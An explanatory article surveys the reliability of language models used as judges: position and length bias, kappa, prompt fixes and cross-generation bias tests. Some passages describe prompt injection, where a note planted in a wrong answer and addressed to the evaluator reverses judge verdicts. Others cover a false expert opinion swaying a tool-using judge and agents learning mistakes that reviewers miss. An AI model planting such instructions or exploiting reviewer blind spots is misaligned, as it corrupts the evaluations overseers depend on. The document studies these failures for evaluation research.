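# The unreliability of language models as judges, and the limits of fixing it through prompts

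## What an LLM judge does and what it means for one to be reliable

An LLM judge, or autograder, is a large language model used to score a text or choose the best of several, usually texts written by other language models. Researchers and companies use LLM judges to rank models, fill public leaderboards and provide the training signal for new models. Their verdicts can change with details that should not matter, such as the order of two answers in the prompt. People who work with these judges disagree about how to fix this. Some rewrite the judge's instructions or break the question into smaller ones. Others think these changes leave much of the problem unsolved and that its causes need to be studied directly.

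People use language models as judges because human grading is slow and expensive. A program can check a multiple-choice answer against a key, but no key exists for a request to write a travel blog post about Hawaii, and older automatic metrics, which compare an answer with a reference text, are of little use there. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) proposed using strong models such as GPT-4 in place of human graders, and built MT-Bench, a set of 80 open-ended questions, to test the idea. Their appendices give the price of human grading as $20 for every 20 questions. *LLM judges on trial*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, also cites the expense and slowness of human grading, along with the growing volume of evaluations, as reasons to automate.

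### From prompt to verdict

In pairwise judging, the model receives a question and two answers and picks the better answer. The template that Zheng and colleagues published begins with an instruction to act as an impartial judge and consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. A list of written criteria like this is called a rubric, and this one is very short. Under the template's next instructions, the model must not let the order of the answers, their length or the assistants' names affect its judgment. It must then give a brief explanation followed by a verdict, written as A or B for the better answer or C for a tie. The user's question and the two answers come last.

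In one published case, GPT-4 judged two answers about business etiquette in Japan, one from GPT-3.5 and one from Vicuna-13B, a small open model. GPT-4 wrote that the first answer was more detailed, because it covered dress code and language and the other did not, and preferred it. In a normal run, a short program would then find the bracketed letter in the output and record a win. Zheng and colleagues swapped the two answers and ran the judge again. This time GPT-4 preferred the other answer, which was now first, and called it more detailed, citing its advice on titles and eye contact. Either explanation would seem well considered to someone who read only that one.

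The program that extracts the verdict can also fail. When Zheng and colleagues tried Vicuna-13B as a judge, between 22.5% and 78.8% of its outputs, depending on the template, did not follow the required format. It often stated its preference in a plain sentence, which a simple search for a bracketed letter would miss.

In pointwise judging, the judge receives a question and a single answer, writes a short explanation and ends with the word "Rating" and a number from 1 to 10 in double brackets. A program averages these ratings over many questions to grade the model under test. This scales better than comparing pairs, because the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of models, so ten models make 45 pairs and a hundred make 4,950. But Zheng and colleagues also noted that a single score may miss a small difference between two answers, and that absolute scores are likely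 to shift more than comparisons do when someone replaces the judge model.

The two formats can give different results for the same pair. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) took 29 tasks with two good answers each and had two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, judge every task 50 times in each format. The average gap between the answers' pointwise scores was only 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other, yet in pairwise mode the same judges still named winners, often by large majorities. Yagubyan takes this as a sign that a forced choice can inflate a weak or non-existent preference. The side-by-side comparison could also have picked up differences that the pointwise scores had little room to show, since both sets of answers averaged above 9 out of 10.

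### Repeatability, bias and validity

Run-to-run reliability is how often a judge repeats its verdict when it gets the identical input again. Yagubyan measures its opposite, the flip rate. Run the judge N times on one pair and count the verdicts for A, for B and for a tie. Then

flip rate = 1 − (largest of the three counts) / N

If 43 of 50 runs favour A, the flip rate is 1 − 43/50, or 14%. The average in his experiment was 13.6%. Many questions had no flips or almost none, but about 28% had flip rates above 20%. Some of this variation may not be random, because his main experiment shuffled the order of the two answers between runs, and a judge that favours one position could change its verdict for that reason alone. He also ran the judges at their default temperature, the setting that controls how much chance enters the choice of each word. Lowering it to zero reduced the inconsistency but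 didn't remove it.

Bias is error in a consistent direction. A vote over many runs cancels much of a judge's random error, but bias recurs in every run, so the vote preserves it. UK AISI lists several biases that studies have reported, including higher grades for outputs from the judge's own model family (self-preference), for longer answers, and for particular styles or keywords. The Japan example shows position bias, which is favouring a response because of where it appears.

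Validity is whether the verdict measures the quality it is supposed to measure. *LLJ Cards* (2026), a proposal for documenting the use of LLM judges, takes its account of validity from the social sciences, where researchers have long had to measure concepts like democracy. Researchers start with a broad concept that has many possible definitions, choose a specific definition and an indicator for it, and then collect scores. With an LLM judge, the concept might be helpfulness, the definition might be "follows the user's instructions and gets the facts right", and the indicator would be the judge together with its prompt. The measurement is valid if the scores can justifiably be interpreted in terms of that definition, so a team that never wrote one down has nothing to check the scores against.

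*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) defines a valid judge as one that keeps its verdict when an edit leaves the relevant quality alone and changes it when a minimal edit alters that quality. The paper tested seven judges in four domains, using human annotators to establish which way each edit should move the verdict. The judges scored 0.945 for stability under edits that should not matter, so they would have passed a test of stability alone, but they scored 0.319 for responsiveness to edits that should matter. They mostly responded when an edit broadened a claim's scope, but mostly failed to respond when it strengthened the claim's commitment.

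A judge can be perfectly consistent and still be no more accurate than chance. Suppose a judge always picks whichever answer comes first, and the test has 100 pairs, with the better answer first in 50 and second in 50. The judge gives the same verdicts on every run, so its run-to-run reliability is perfect, but it is right on only 50 pairs. Repeating the test never exposes the fault. Swapping the answers does, because all 100 of the judge's preferences reverse. A test set in which the better answer always came first would hide the fault completely, because the judge would score 100%. RewardBench, a widely used test set for judges, puts the preferred answer first in every pair, so anyone who uses it has to shuffle the positions, as Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) did in *Reliability without Validity*.

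Their study ran 21 judges from nine providers and found milder versions of the always-first judge among real models. Qwen 3 8B scored 0.992 on run-to-run reliability, the highest in the group, but its position bias was 0.192, on a measure where 0 means the first answer wins half the time and 0.5 is the worst possible value. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.988 on reliability and 0.125 on position bias. These are two of the sixteen judges that took both tests, and both are small or low-cost models; Gemini 2.5 Pro had a position bias of only 0.002. All the runs used temperature zero, where high repeatability is almost guaranteed, so it is weak evidence that a judge is good.

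### Agreement beyond chance

The usual evidence for validity is agreement with human graders, and a raw percentage of agreement flatters the judge, because two raters who never read the texts would also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa removes the part that chance would produce:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed share of items on which the two raters agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree if each assigned labels at random in their own usual proportions. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance-level agreement gives 0.

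Suppose a judge and a human label answers "pass" or "fail" and agree on 85% of them. If each uses the two labels equally often, chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50, and kappa is (0.85 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.70. If each instead passes 80% of the answers, chance agreement rises to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, and the same 85% agreement gives a kappa of (0.85 − 0.68) / 0.32, or about 0.53. In the second case, the judge has shown less skill at telling good answers from bad. The always-first judge agrees with the human 50% of the time, the same as chance, so its kappa is zero.

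In the field's best-known result, Zheng and colleagues reported that GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85% of MT-Bench votes, while the experts agreed with each other on 81%. Those figures exclude ties. With ties included, GPT-4 and the experts agreed on 66% of votes, which gives a kappa of about 0.49 if chance agreement is one third. The experts agreed with each other on 63%, so GPT-4 still looks like a fair substitute for one more human. The comparison slightly favours the judge, as Zheng and colleagues acknowledge in their appendix. If three people vote A, A and B, only one of the three pairs agrees, while a judge that votes A agrees with two of the three people.

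Norman and colleagues found the same kind of drop in every judge they tested, with raw agreement on MT-Bench exceeding kappa by 34 to 41 percentage points. They attribute the gap to chance and conclude that 85% agreement there amounts to a kappa near 0.48, but with chance agreement at one third, the formula gives about 0.78. Their raw figure excludes the items that humans called a tie, while their kappa apparently includes them, so much of the gap probably reflects trouble with ties. Their advice to report kappa still holds, provided that both figures cover the same items.

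### The argument in three premises

The case for studying the causes of judge failure directly, instead of continuing to refine prompts, runs as follows.

1. Current LLM judges still fail in ways that matter.
2. Prompt-level fixes and criteria decomposition leave much of that failure in place.
3. What is left has causes that a prompt does not alter.

Therefore those causes need systematic study.

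A prompt-level fix is any change to the text the judge receives that leaves the model's weights as they are, such as new wording, worked examples, a request to reason first or a finer rubric. Criteria decomposition splits one overall judgement into smaller questions and combines the answers into a score. The argument needs all three premises. If the next generation of models will remove a failure, it makes more sense to wait than to do research, and if some untried prompt would remove it, the solution is to use that prompt.

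Norman and colleagues found that current judges still show position bias, and *A Judge Should Know What Changed* found that they still fail on changes of meaning. The main reply is that judges have improved greatly where answers can be checked. On JudgeBench, a benchmark of items with objectively correct answers, Norman and colleagues measured a kappa of 0.31 for GPT-4o, released in May 2024, and 0.88 for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026.

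James Padolsey, founding engineer at the Collective Intelligence Project, argues in *LLM Judges Are Unreliable* that prompts leave much of the failure in place. The tests covered about a dozen models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In pooled results from eight of them, the models chose the second of two responses about 61% of the time. A forum post had already described this preference in 2024. Neutral labels such as "ID_123" reduced it by 4 to 7 percentage points but often left a noticeable preference. An explicit instruction to avoid position bias increased the preference for the second option by more than 5 points under one labelling scheme and had different effects under others.

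Scores also changed with the prompt. One model gave an argument 5 out of 5 for clarity when clarity was the only criterion and 4 out of 5 when it scored several criteria together. The same text averaged 1.68 for sexism on a scale of numbers and 3.17 on a scale of letters. Padolsey gives no margins of error for these averages, and some of the examples are single striking cases, so they are better evidence that wording matters than of how much it matters. He still recommends neutral labels, swapped positions and tests of every component of the prompt, but regards none of these measures as sufficient alone. The main reply to the premise is that some prompt changes have worked well. Zheng and colleagues raised the share of GPT-4's verdicts that stayed the same after a swap of positions from 65.0% to 77.5% by adding three worked examples. They also cut its errors in grading ten mathematics questions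 from 14 out of 20 to 3 out of 20 by supplying a reference answer.

The idea that the remaining failures have deeper causes is as old as the method. Zheng and colleagues suspected that position bias might come from the training data or from the way these models process text from left to right, but left the matter for later work. Padolsey suggests that because a language model processes its instructions and the material it judges in one continuous context, any word of an essay can affect how the model follows the instruction to grade it. Both explanations are conjectures that their proponents did not test. Other causes may lie in the task, since competent people using the same criteria can reasonably reach different verdicts. The main counterargument is that a bias rooted in the model can still change with the wording of the prompt. When Zheng and colleagues only renamed the two assistants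 in the prompt, the share of verdicts from Claude-v1, a 2023 model, that stayed the same after the answers swapped positions rose from 23.8% to 56.2%.

*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni et al., 2025) uses measurement theory to question the assumptions behind the use of LLM judges.

### What depends on the answer

A biased judge moves models up or down a leaderboard for reasons unrelated to their quality. When developers use the judge's score as a training reward, the new model learns to produce whatever the judge favours. Safety evaluators also use LLM judges, including in tests of whether a model could help with a cyber attack or copy itself beyond human control. A judge that misreads the transcripts of those tests can make a dangerous model look harmless. Unreliable judging has its most far-reaching effects in automated alignment research, in which AI agents would do a growing share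 of the work of making later AI systems safe.

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) sets out the worry about that last use. It separates crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, where experts reliably agree on what counts as success, from fuzzy tasks, which lack clear criteria. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise, such as telling whether a picture contains a bus. The hard ones are those on which human judgement is systematically wrong, and Bowkis and colleagues think alignment research has many of them. One example is deciding how much an honesty test on today's model reveals about future models. An agent that learns from human approval on such tasks will make the mistakes that reviewers tend to miss, even if it doesn't intend to deceive anyone. An LLM judge doesn't easily solve this problem, because nobody has a trustworthy set of human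 answers to validate it against.

Errors do more harm when they occur together. Suppose ten papers by AI agents each support the conclusion that the next model is safe. They make a strong case if they are independent, but count for little more than one paper if they all rest on the same mistaken assumption. Agents with the same weights and training data are likely to share assumptions. Bowkis and colleagues say that splitting the work into smaller questions helps only partly, because some of those questions still require judgement and existing methods cannot properly recombine answers whose errors are linked. They consider splitting worthwhile as long as each piece is easier to judge correctly than the whole, but think it is an open question how far the pieces of real alignment research meet that condition.

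## Which failures have faded in newer models and which remain

Current judges still fail in ways that matter. Judge models change every few months, so a failure found in 2023 is weak evidence about judges in 2026. The most useful studies therefore run the same test on old and new models. In these studies, the best judges now rarely pick a wrong answer over a right one, and answer order affects them much less than it affected GPT-4o. However, an emotional tone, an invented citation or padding still changes many of their verdicts.

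### The early findings

In early studies, swapping the two answers changed between 25% and 50% of verdicts, depending on the judge, according to a summary by Norman and colleagues. In the test by Zheng and colleagues, it changed 35% of GPT-4's verdicts. Length was the other well-known problem. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) cites a 2023 finding that LLM judges favoured longer answers more strongly than humans do, and a 2024 test of six biases that found signs of bias in about 40% of comparisons.

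### Checkable answers and human preferences

Norman and colleagues collected about 541,000 judgements on three benchmarks in March and April 2026. JudgeBench has 350 pairs in which one answer is objectively correct. MT-Bench supplies 2,391 comparisons by human experts, and RewardBench supplies 2,981 pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer.

Newer models score much higher on JudgeBench. GPT-4o agreed with the correct label on 66.7% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. GPT-4.1 reached 75.1%, GPT-5.4 81.2%, Claude Opus 4.6 95.6% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 96.4%. These figures may understate what the newer models can do, because Norman and colleagues switched off or reduced the hidden reasoning of several of them to keep the comparison even.

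Reasoning makes a big difference on this benchmark. In *To Jev or Not to Jev*, Subramanian (2026) measured 84.4% for GPT-5.6 without reasoning and 93.1% with it. Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with four billion parameters, rose from 65.6% to 84.0% with reasoning. A recent release date is a much less reliable sign of a high score. GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, scored 69.6% in tests by Norman and colleagues, three points above GPT-4o. Claude Haiku 5.5, an even newer small model, scored 70.1% in Subramanian's tests, where it gave a verdict and a probability but no explanation.

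On MT-Bench, the same 21 judges all had a kappa between 0.38 and 0.51. From GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, kappa nearly doubled on JudgeBench, from 0.31 to 0.61, but barely changed on MT-Bench, from 0.451 to 0.457.

The gap between raw agreement and kappa, which Norman and colleagues call kappa deflation, averaged 39 points on MT-Bench, 24 on JudgeBench and 10 on RewardBench. Chance agreement accounts for most of the two smaller gaps. If the two labels are equally common, the kappa formula predicts a gap of about 21 points at JudgeBench's average raw agreement and 9 at RewardBench's. For MT-Bench, which has three labels, it predicts only about 8. This supports the suspicion that most of the MT-Bench gap comes from ties, which the raw figure leaves out.

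Kappa is therefore the better guide to MT-Bench, and it can be converted to a percentage. If chance agreement is one third, Claude Opus 4.6's kappa of 0.489 corresponds to agreement on 66% of items, ties included, the same figure Zheng and colleagues reported for GPT-4 in 2023. This measure shows no improvement in three years, but there was little room for any, because the human experts agreed with each other on only 63% of votes. Subramanian's results without ties also differ little between models. On 313 MT-Bench pairs, every judge he ran agreed with the humans between 80% and 86% of the time, with GPT-5.6 at 83.1% and the much smaller Qwen3.5-4B at 81.5%.

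Newer models do better on one set of preference data. Lukassen and colleagues used 439 questions from public datasets for training chat models, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. GPT-3.5 Turbo picked the preferred answer 56% of the time and GPT-4o 65%, while five models from 2026 ranged from 72% to 80%. This is weak evidence that judges have moved closer to human taste, because some of the questions are about programming or facts, where better knowledge helps. The newer models may also have seen the answers in training, and some of the rejected answers may be as good as the preferred ones.

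### The same bias tests on old and new judges

Lukassen and colleagues also ran the most direct comparison of biases across model generations. They built on CALM, a benchmark that takes a question with a better and a worse answer, changes something that should not matter, and checks whether the verdict changes. They used CALM's tests for nine of its twelve biases, leaving out self-preference among others, and added three tests of their own.

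They tested seven LLM judges. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o were from 2024, and the other five were from 2026: Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B. They also tested eight typed decision models, which read a text and a question with fixed options and return a probability for each option, without writing any text. Most are language models fine-tuned for this purpose.

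A judge may change its verdict after an edit simply because it changes some verdicts every time. To separate the two, Lukassen and colleagues sent each of 972 original prompts twice and each of 13,251 altered prompts once. They then calculated

excess = (share of verdicts that changed after the edit) − (share that changed on plain repetition)

Claude Haiku 5.5 changed about 15% of its verdicts when the answers swapped places, but it also changed about 9% when it was given the same prompt again. The swap therefore accounts for about 6 changed verdicts per 100.

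The measure understates the effect of an edit. Suppose the edit alone would change 20 verdicts in 100 and chance alone would change 10. Chance reverses about 2 of the edit's 20 changes, leaving 18, and changes about 8 of the other 80 verdicts. That makes 26 changed verdicts, and subtracting the 10 expected by chance leaves an excess of 16 rather than 20. Lukassen and colleagues call an effect a bias only if the whole 95% confidence interval of the excess is above 5 in 100. In one test, the edit breaks the reasoning in the better answer, so the verdict should change, and the excess instead counts the flaws that the judge missed.

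Position bias shrank the most. The excess was 37 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21 for GPT-4o, but only 3 for GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, 1 for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 6 for the other two 2026 judges. No 2026 judge met the threshold for position bias. The prompt told every judge to ignore the order, so this result covers only judges given that instruction, though the 2024 models were given it too and still showed the bias.

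A famous name also had little effect on the 2026 judges. When the prompt attributed the worse answer to a strong model and the better one to a weak model, the excess was 10 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 6 for GPT-4o and at most 6 for the newer judges. Notes about an assistant's identity, such as "refugee", affected the newer judges no more than the neutral note "software engineer".

Missed reasoning errors have declined less steadily. GPT-3.5 Turbo overlooked 35 broken arguments in 100 beyond chance and GPT-4o only 1, while the 2026 judges overlooked between 2 and 10. These were crude errors that GPT-4-Turbo had inserted. The judges in *A Judge Should Know What Changed* did far worse when a small edit altered the meaning of a claim, so a good score on this test is weak evidence that a judge can make fine distinctions.

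Averaged over all twelve tests, the median 2026 judge had an excess of 9.7, slightly worse than GPT-4o's 8.7. This is due to two of the added tests, which put padding or a citation on the better answer, so a judge that dislikes padding or citations will make mistakes. On CALM's own nine tests, the median 2026 judge had an excess of about 7, compared with 9 for GPT-4o.

The older biases reappear in the decision models. All eight had a position bias, with an excess between 8 and 24. Two of them, Perplexity Decider and Clef, are built on Qwen3.8-27B. When the prompt claimed that most people preferred the worse answer, the excess was 6 for Qwen3.8-27B but 26 and 27 for the two decision models. Lukassen and colleagues could not tell whether the cause was the fine-tuning, the form of the request, the lack of an explanation or the way the software reads off the verdict. At the median, an LLM judge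 from 2026 costs 37 times as much as a decision model, so many users have a reason to switch to decision models despite their greater bias.

### Tone, citations and padding

Emotional tone had the largest effect. Lukassen and colleagues tested judges on answers that GPT-4-Turbo had rewritten in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone. The excess was 17 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 30 for GPT-4o and between 29 and 38 for the 2026 judges. These figures are lowered by the half of the rewrites that were applied to the worse answer, where they rarely changed the verdict. When the better answer was rewritten, the median 2026 judge's accuracy fell from 97% to 30%. Anger did the most damage, with the median judge keeping only 20% of its verdicts, compared with 56% for a cheerful tone.

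Those numbers do not mean that judges accept false answers, because both answers in this part of the data are correct. One question gives the price of a book and asks for the price of a pen. The better answer sets out the steps plainly, and the worse one reaches the same price in slang and ends with "dude". The two differ mainly in clarity, so an anguished rewrite of the better answer may remove what made it better. Lukassen and colleagues accept this objection. They also found that some rewrites changed almost every LLM judge's verdict and others almost none, as would happen if some rewrites altered more than the tone. Only human verdicts on the same rewrites could settle whether the objection is right.

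Tone seems to matter less when one answer is wrong. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested three judges on science questions from an earlier study, in which a positive tone is meant to mislead the judge. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the correct answer 86.4% of the time, so tone can have caused errors on at most 13.6% of the questions.

In CALM's tests, judges trusted invented citations. In the later tests, only GPT-3.5 Turbo still did, while GPT-4o and all five 2026 judges marked an answer down for having one. The median 2026 judge's accuracy rose from 67% to 89% when the invented citation was on the worse answer, and fell to 31% when it was on the better one. The rise doesn't show better judgement, because the judge was reacting to the citation in both cases.

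Distrusting these citations may be reasonable, because they were fake and some were implausible. Lukassen and colleagues say that only a test with real sources could show a bias. Results from Yin and colleagues suggest that fake sources may still attract some judges. In their test, the false answers had invented citations and scholarly jargon, while the correct answers were plain. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the correct answer 78.8% of the time, and Gemma 4 26B, a smaller open model, did so 51.0% of the time. But Yin and colleagues list no score for the same questions without citations, so some of the errors may come from the difficulty of the questions.

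The effect of padding also reversed. When the worse answer was padded, the excess was 16 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and between 0 and 3 for the 2026 judges, so newer judges have largely stopped rewarding empty length. When the better answer had the same kind of padding, the 2026 judges had an excess between 10 and 19, and their median accuracy fell from 97% to 85%. GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy rose from 86% to 95% because it favored the extra words. The instructions told the judges to ignore length, and the answer they switched to was less clear, so a reader's preference for answers without padding would not justify the switch.

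This makes it harder to interpret Norman and colleagues' report that length bias has almost vanished. The correlation they measured between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for all 21 judges. A judge could have a correlation close to zero if it rewarded length in some pairs and penalised it in others. *Judging the Judges* (2026) separated the two cases for five models. Most favoured longer answers overall, while Claude Sonnet 4 preferred concise ones. When the shorter answer was missing real content, all five chose the complete one at least 88% of the time.

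Newer judges discount plain filler, but an elaborate style can still help a bad answer. RM-Bench is a benchmark that varies the style of good and bad answers. Subramanian reports that GPT-5.6 without reasoning lost 11.3 points of accuracy on it when the worse answer was the more elaborate one.

### Other opinions and planted instructions

Newer judges are much less swayed by claims about what most people think. The excess was 15 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 3 for GPT-4o and between 1 and 6 for the 2026 judges, none of which met the threshold for a bias. An expert's opinion may sway them more. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) describes a judge that could use tools to inspect the work it was grading, a transfer of 200 rows between databases. The judge confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived. It gave the work 0.99 when it saw no outside opinion, but after reading a false assessment from a supposed expert,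 it gave 0.70 and failed the work. This is a single case, but it shows that a false opinion can change a judge's verdict even after the judge has checked the facts.

Resistance to planted instructions depends heavily on the model. Subramanian ended the wrong answer with a note addressed to the evaluator. The note reversed 0.4% of correct verdicts by Claude Opus 5.5, 2.3% by GPT-5.6 without reasoning, and 77.3% by Qwen3.5-4B. Among the 14 decision models he tested, the rate ranged from zero to 49%.

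### Why studies still find order effects

Recent results differ on how much position bias remains. Norman and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 changed only 3.8% of its verdicts on MT-Bench and 2.2% on JudgeBench after the two answers switched places. Yin and colleagues tested the same model on 500 pairs from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two answers, and it changed 12.6% of its verdicts. *BayesJudge* (2026) found a much stronger effect in a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, on SummEval, a set of machine-written news summaries. In 794 of the 908 verdicts that depended on the order, the model chose whichever summary came second both times, and in only one did it choose the first both times.

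Much of the difference comes from how close the two answers are in quality. A judge has reason to choose a plainly better answer in either position, but a slight lean towards one position can decide between two close answers. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, measured this with school texts that teachers had ranked by how easy they were to understand. After the two texts swapped positions, GPT-5.4-mini kept 96% of its verdicts on pairs that were far apart in the ranking, but only 66% on pairs that were close.

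An item's difficulty also depends on the judge. GPT-4o-mini changed 12.7% of its verdicts on MT-Bench and 38.0% on JudgeBench, where it often could not tell which answer was correct. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro usually could, and they changed fewer verdicts on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench. Some of the fall in position bias therefore probably comes from greater knowledge, and the bias may return on questions that are hard for the new models.

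A swap test on easy pairs can miss position effects. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) tested for them by swapping answers from two models of clearly different strength, then used one fixed order for every comparison in its main experiment. It acknowledges that a position effect could remain among the nearly equal pairs, which it did not swap.

The type of text can even reverse which position a model favours. When GPT-5.4-mini changed its verdict, it favoured the first text in 97% of cases on the school texts but in 3% on student essays. GPT-4o-mini's preference also reversed between studies. Yagubyan found that it mostly favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 questions, while *BayesJudge* found that it usually chose the second summary when its verdict depended on the order. A finding that a model "prefers the second answer" may therefore hold only for the texts and prompt tested.

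Allowing ties can also hide order effects. An undecided judge can call a tie in both orders, so its verdict doesn't change, whereas a judge that has to pick a winner will often choose by position. Lukassen and colleagues did not offer their judges a tie, which makes the small order effects they found in the 2026 models more convincing. Brocai and Becker point out that anyone who combines both orders can treat a changed verdict as a tie, and that such verdicts do little harm to an overall ranking when they occur on close pairs.

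Ties may also have distorted the position bias scores of Norman and colleagues, which are supposed to measure how far the first answer's share of wins is from one half. When a test shows every pair in both orders, a verdict that stays the same gives each position one win. Without ties, only changed verdicts can move the share away from one half, and by at most half the rate of such changes. Qwen 3 8B changed 18.9% of its verdicts, so its score should be no higher than 0.095, but the published score is 0.192. One possible reason is that the calculation counts every tie as a loss for the first answer, which would make a judge that often calls ties look biased even if it ignored the order. The rate of changed verdicts is a safer measure, and by that measure Qwen 3 8B is still among the judges most sensitive to order.

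That plain rate is also flawed, because it includes random changes. MiniMax M2.7, released in March 2026, changed 18.1% of its verdicts after a swap but had a position bias score of only 0.020. It also had the lowest run-to-run reliability in the group, so much of its inconsistency is probably unrelated to order. In the tests by Lukassen and colleagues, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Qwen3.8-27B each changed about 15% of their verdicts after a swap, and repeating the comparison without a swap produced more than half as many changes. Someone who runs such a judge once, in one order, risks both position bias and random error.

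### The record for each failure

In the table, "excess" is how many more verdicts per 100 changed than would change from repetition alone, as measured by Lukassen and colleagues. For missed reasoning errors, it is how many more flaws the judge overlooked than would be expected by chance.

| Failure | Older judges | Judges of 2026 unless noted | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a wrong answer over a correct one | GPT-4o right on 66.7% of JudgeBench | Claude Opus 4.6 right on 95.6%, GPT-5.4-mini on 69.6% (Norman and colleagues) | Faded in the strongest judges |
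| Disagreeing with human preferences on MT-Bench | GPT-4 kappa about 0.49 | Kappa 0.38 to 0.51, including some models from 2024 and 2025; the human experts' own agreement is little higher than chance-corrected 0.44 | Persistent, with little room to improve |
| Position bias | Excess 37 and 21 | Excess 1 to 6, but 8 to 24 in decision models; larger effects on close pairs | Mixed |
| Rewarding padding on the worse answer | Excess 16 and 2 | Excess 0 to 3 | Faded |
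| Marking down a better answer for padding | GPT-4o excess 4; GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded padding | Excess 10 to 19 | Persistent, and stronger than before |
| Reacting to emotional tone | Excess 17 and 30 | Excess 29 to 38, though the rewrites may also reduce clarity | Persistent |
| Reacting to an invented citation on the better answer | Excess 7 and 14 | Excess 26 to 35, though distrust of fake sources may be justified | Persistent |
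| Favouring a famous model's name | Excess 10 and 6 | Excess 1 to 6 | Faded |
| Following other people's opinions | Excess 15 and 3 for a claimed majority | Excess 1 to 6; a false expert opinion changed a tool-using judge's verdict (*Grounded but Not Immune*) | Mixed |
| Missing broken reasoning | Excess 35 and 1 | Excess 2 to 10 | Mixed |
| Obeying instructions planted in an answer | No comparable figure | 0.4% to 2.3% of correct verdicts reversed in larger judges and Claude Haiku 5.5, 77.3% in Qwen3.5-4B (Subramanian) | Mixed |
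| Changing the verdict on an identical prompt | About 4% to 5% of verdicts on the preference questions | About 2% to 9% on the same questions (Lukassen and colleagues) | Mixed |

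## Rewriting the judge's instructions

Editing the prompt is the obvious first response to these failures, because it costs little and works on models whose weights researchers can't access. Most edits tested on recent judges raise accuracy by a few points, and a handful raise it by more than ten. The gains depend heavily on the model. An edit can also bring a judge's verdicts closer to human ones while leaving its biases in place or adding a new one.

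### What each kind of edit could fix

Clearer criteria can stop a judge from grading the wrong quality. If people rated texts for coherence but the prompt only says to rate how good each text is, the judge may grade something else and disagree with them, even if it reads the text well. Naming the criterion in the prompt removes that error. It doesn't help when the judge lacks the ability to apply the criterion, as when it is told to check a proof it cannot follow.

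A warning against a bias works only if the model can detect the feature it should ignore and correct by the right amount. Such warnings have worked poorly so far. The judges tested by Lukassen and colleagues had them, yet GPT-4o still followed the order of the answers, and the 2026 judges may have overcorrected for padding. Padolsey's warning about position sometimes had the opposite effect.

Worked examples show the judge what a particular score or verdict looks like. They could help a judge that is too generous, or one that gives nearly everything an 8.

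A language model generates each word based on the words before it, so a written analysis can change the verdict only if it comes first. A judge asked to reason before its verdict can solve a maths problem itself before grading someone else's solution, but it can also use the reasoning to justify a first impression. In the business etiquette example, GPT-4 wrote its explanation before its verdict and still chose whichever answer was listed first.

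Automatic prompt search uses a program to try many wordings on items with human labels and keep the one that agrees best with those labels. It can reduce any error that the labels reveal, including errors nobody thought to look for, but the winning prompt may work well only on those items. Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, faced the same risk when they tuned a formula for combining two judges' scores. The combination was right on 83.2% of the items used for tuning but on 80.2% of new ones, slightly below the 81.5% that the stronger judge achieved alone. There were only about 340 new items, so chance could explain the drop.

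### More detail in the criteria

Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluator*, measured what each extra layer of instruction adds. They used eight datasets of texts that people had rated on 34 criteria in total, including fluency and empathy. Their simplest prompt asked for a quality score from 1 to 5. A second prompt added the name of the criterion, such as "logicality", and a third added its definition and a description of what a text needs to earn each score.

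GPT-4 Turbo's correlation with human ratings was 0.414 with the barest prompt, 0.468 with the criterion's name and 0.469 with the full rubric. Nearly all of the gain came from naming the criterion, as expected, since the barest prompt left out what people had been rating. Smaller models varied more. The rubric raised Llama 3 8B's correlation from 0.294 to 0.352 and lowered Phi-3 Medium's from 0.367 to 0.334.

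Descriptions helped most where it was hard to tell from a criterion's name how people had applied it. The average correlation rose from 0.273 to 0.340 on one set of machine-written stories, but only from 0.369 to 0.376 on news summaries. Results for single criteria varied more. With the full rubric, agreement on harmlessness rose from 0.749 to 0.928, but agreement on insightfulness fell from 0.444 to 0.339.

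Another finding suggests why the rubric had so little effect. Murugadoss and colleagues also scored each text without instructions, using its perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable the text is to the model. On criteria about writing quality, perplexity matched human ratings better than the prompted scores did, with a correlation of 0.51 against 0.44. The models apparently contained information about writing quality that the prompted scores did not reflect.

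The opposite happened with logical correctness, where the judge has to know whether a solution is right. GPT-4 Turbo reached a correlation of 0.68 and Llama 3 70B only 0.34. Every model except GPT-4 Turbo mostly gave high scores to wrong solutions. Murugadoss and colleagues suspect that a judge must be able to solve a task before it can grade it, and a rubric does not supply that ability.

All of those models are now old. The best evidence that clearer criteria help recent ones comes from Lail and Markham, who work for Composo AI, an evaluation vendor. They used 1,753 questions from RewardBench 2, each with one correct response and three worse ones. The judge rates each response separately from 1 to 10, and it gets the question right only if the correct response scores higher than all three others.

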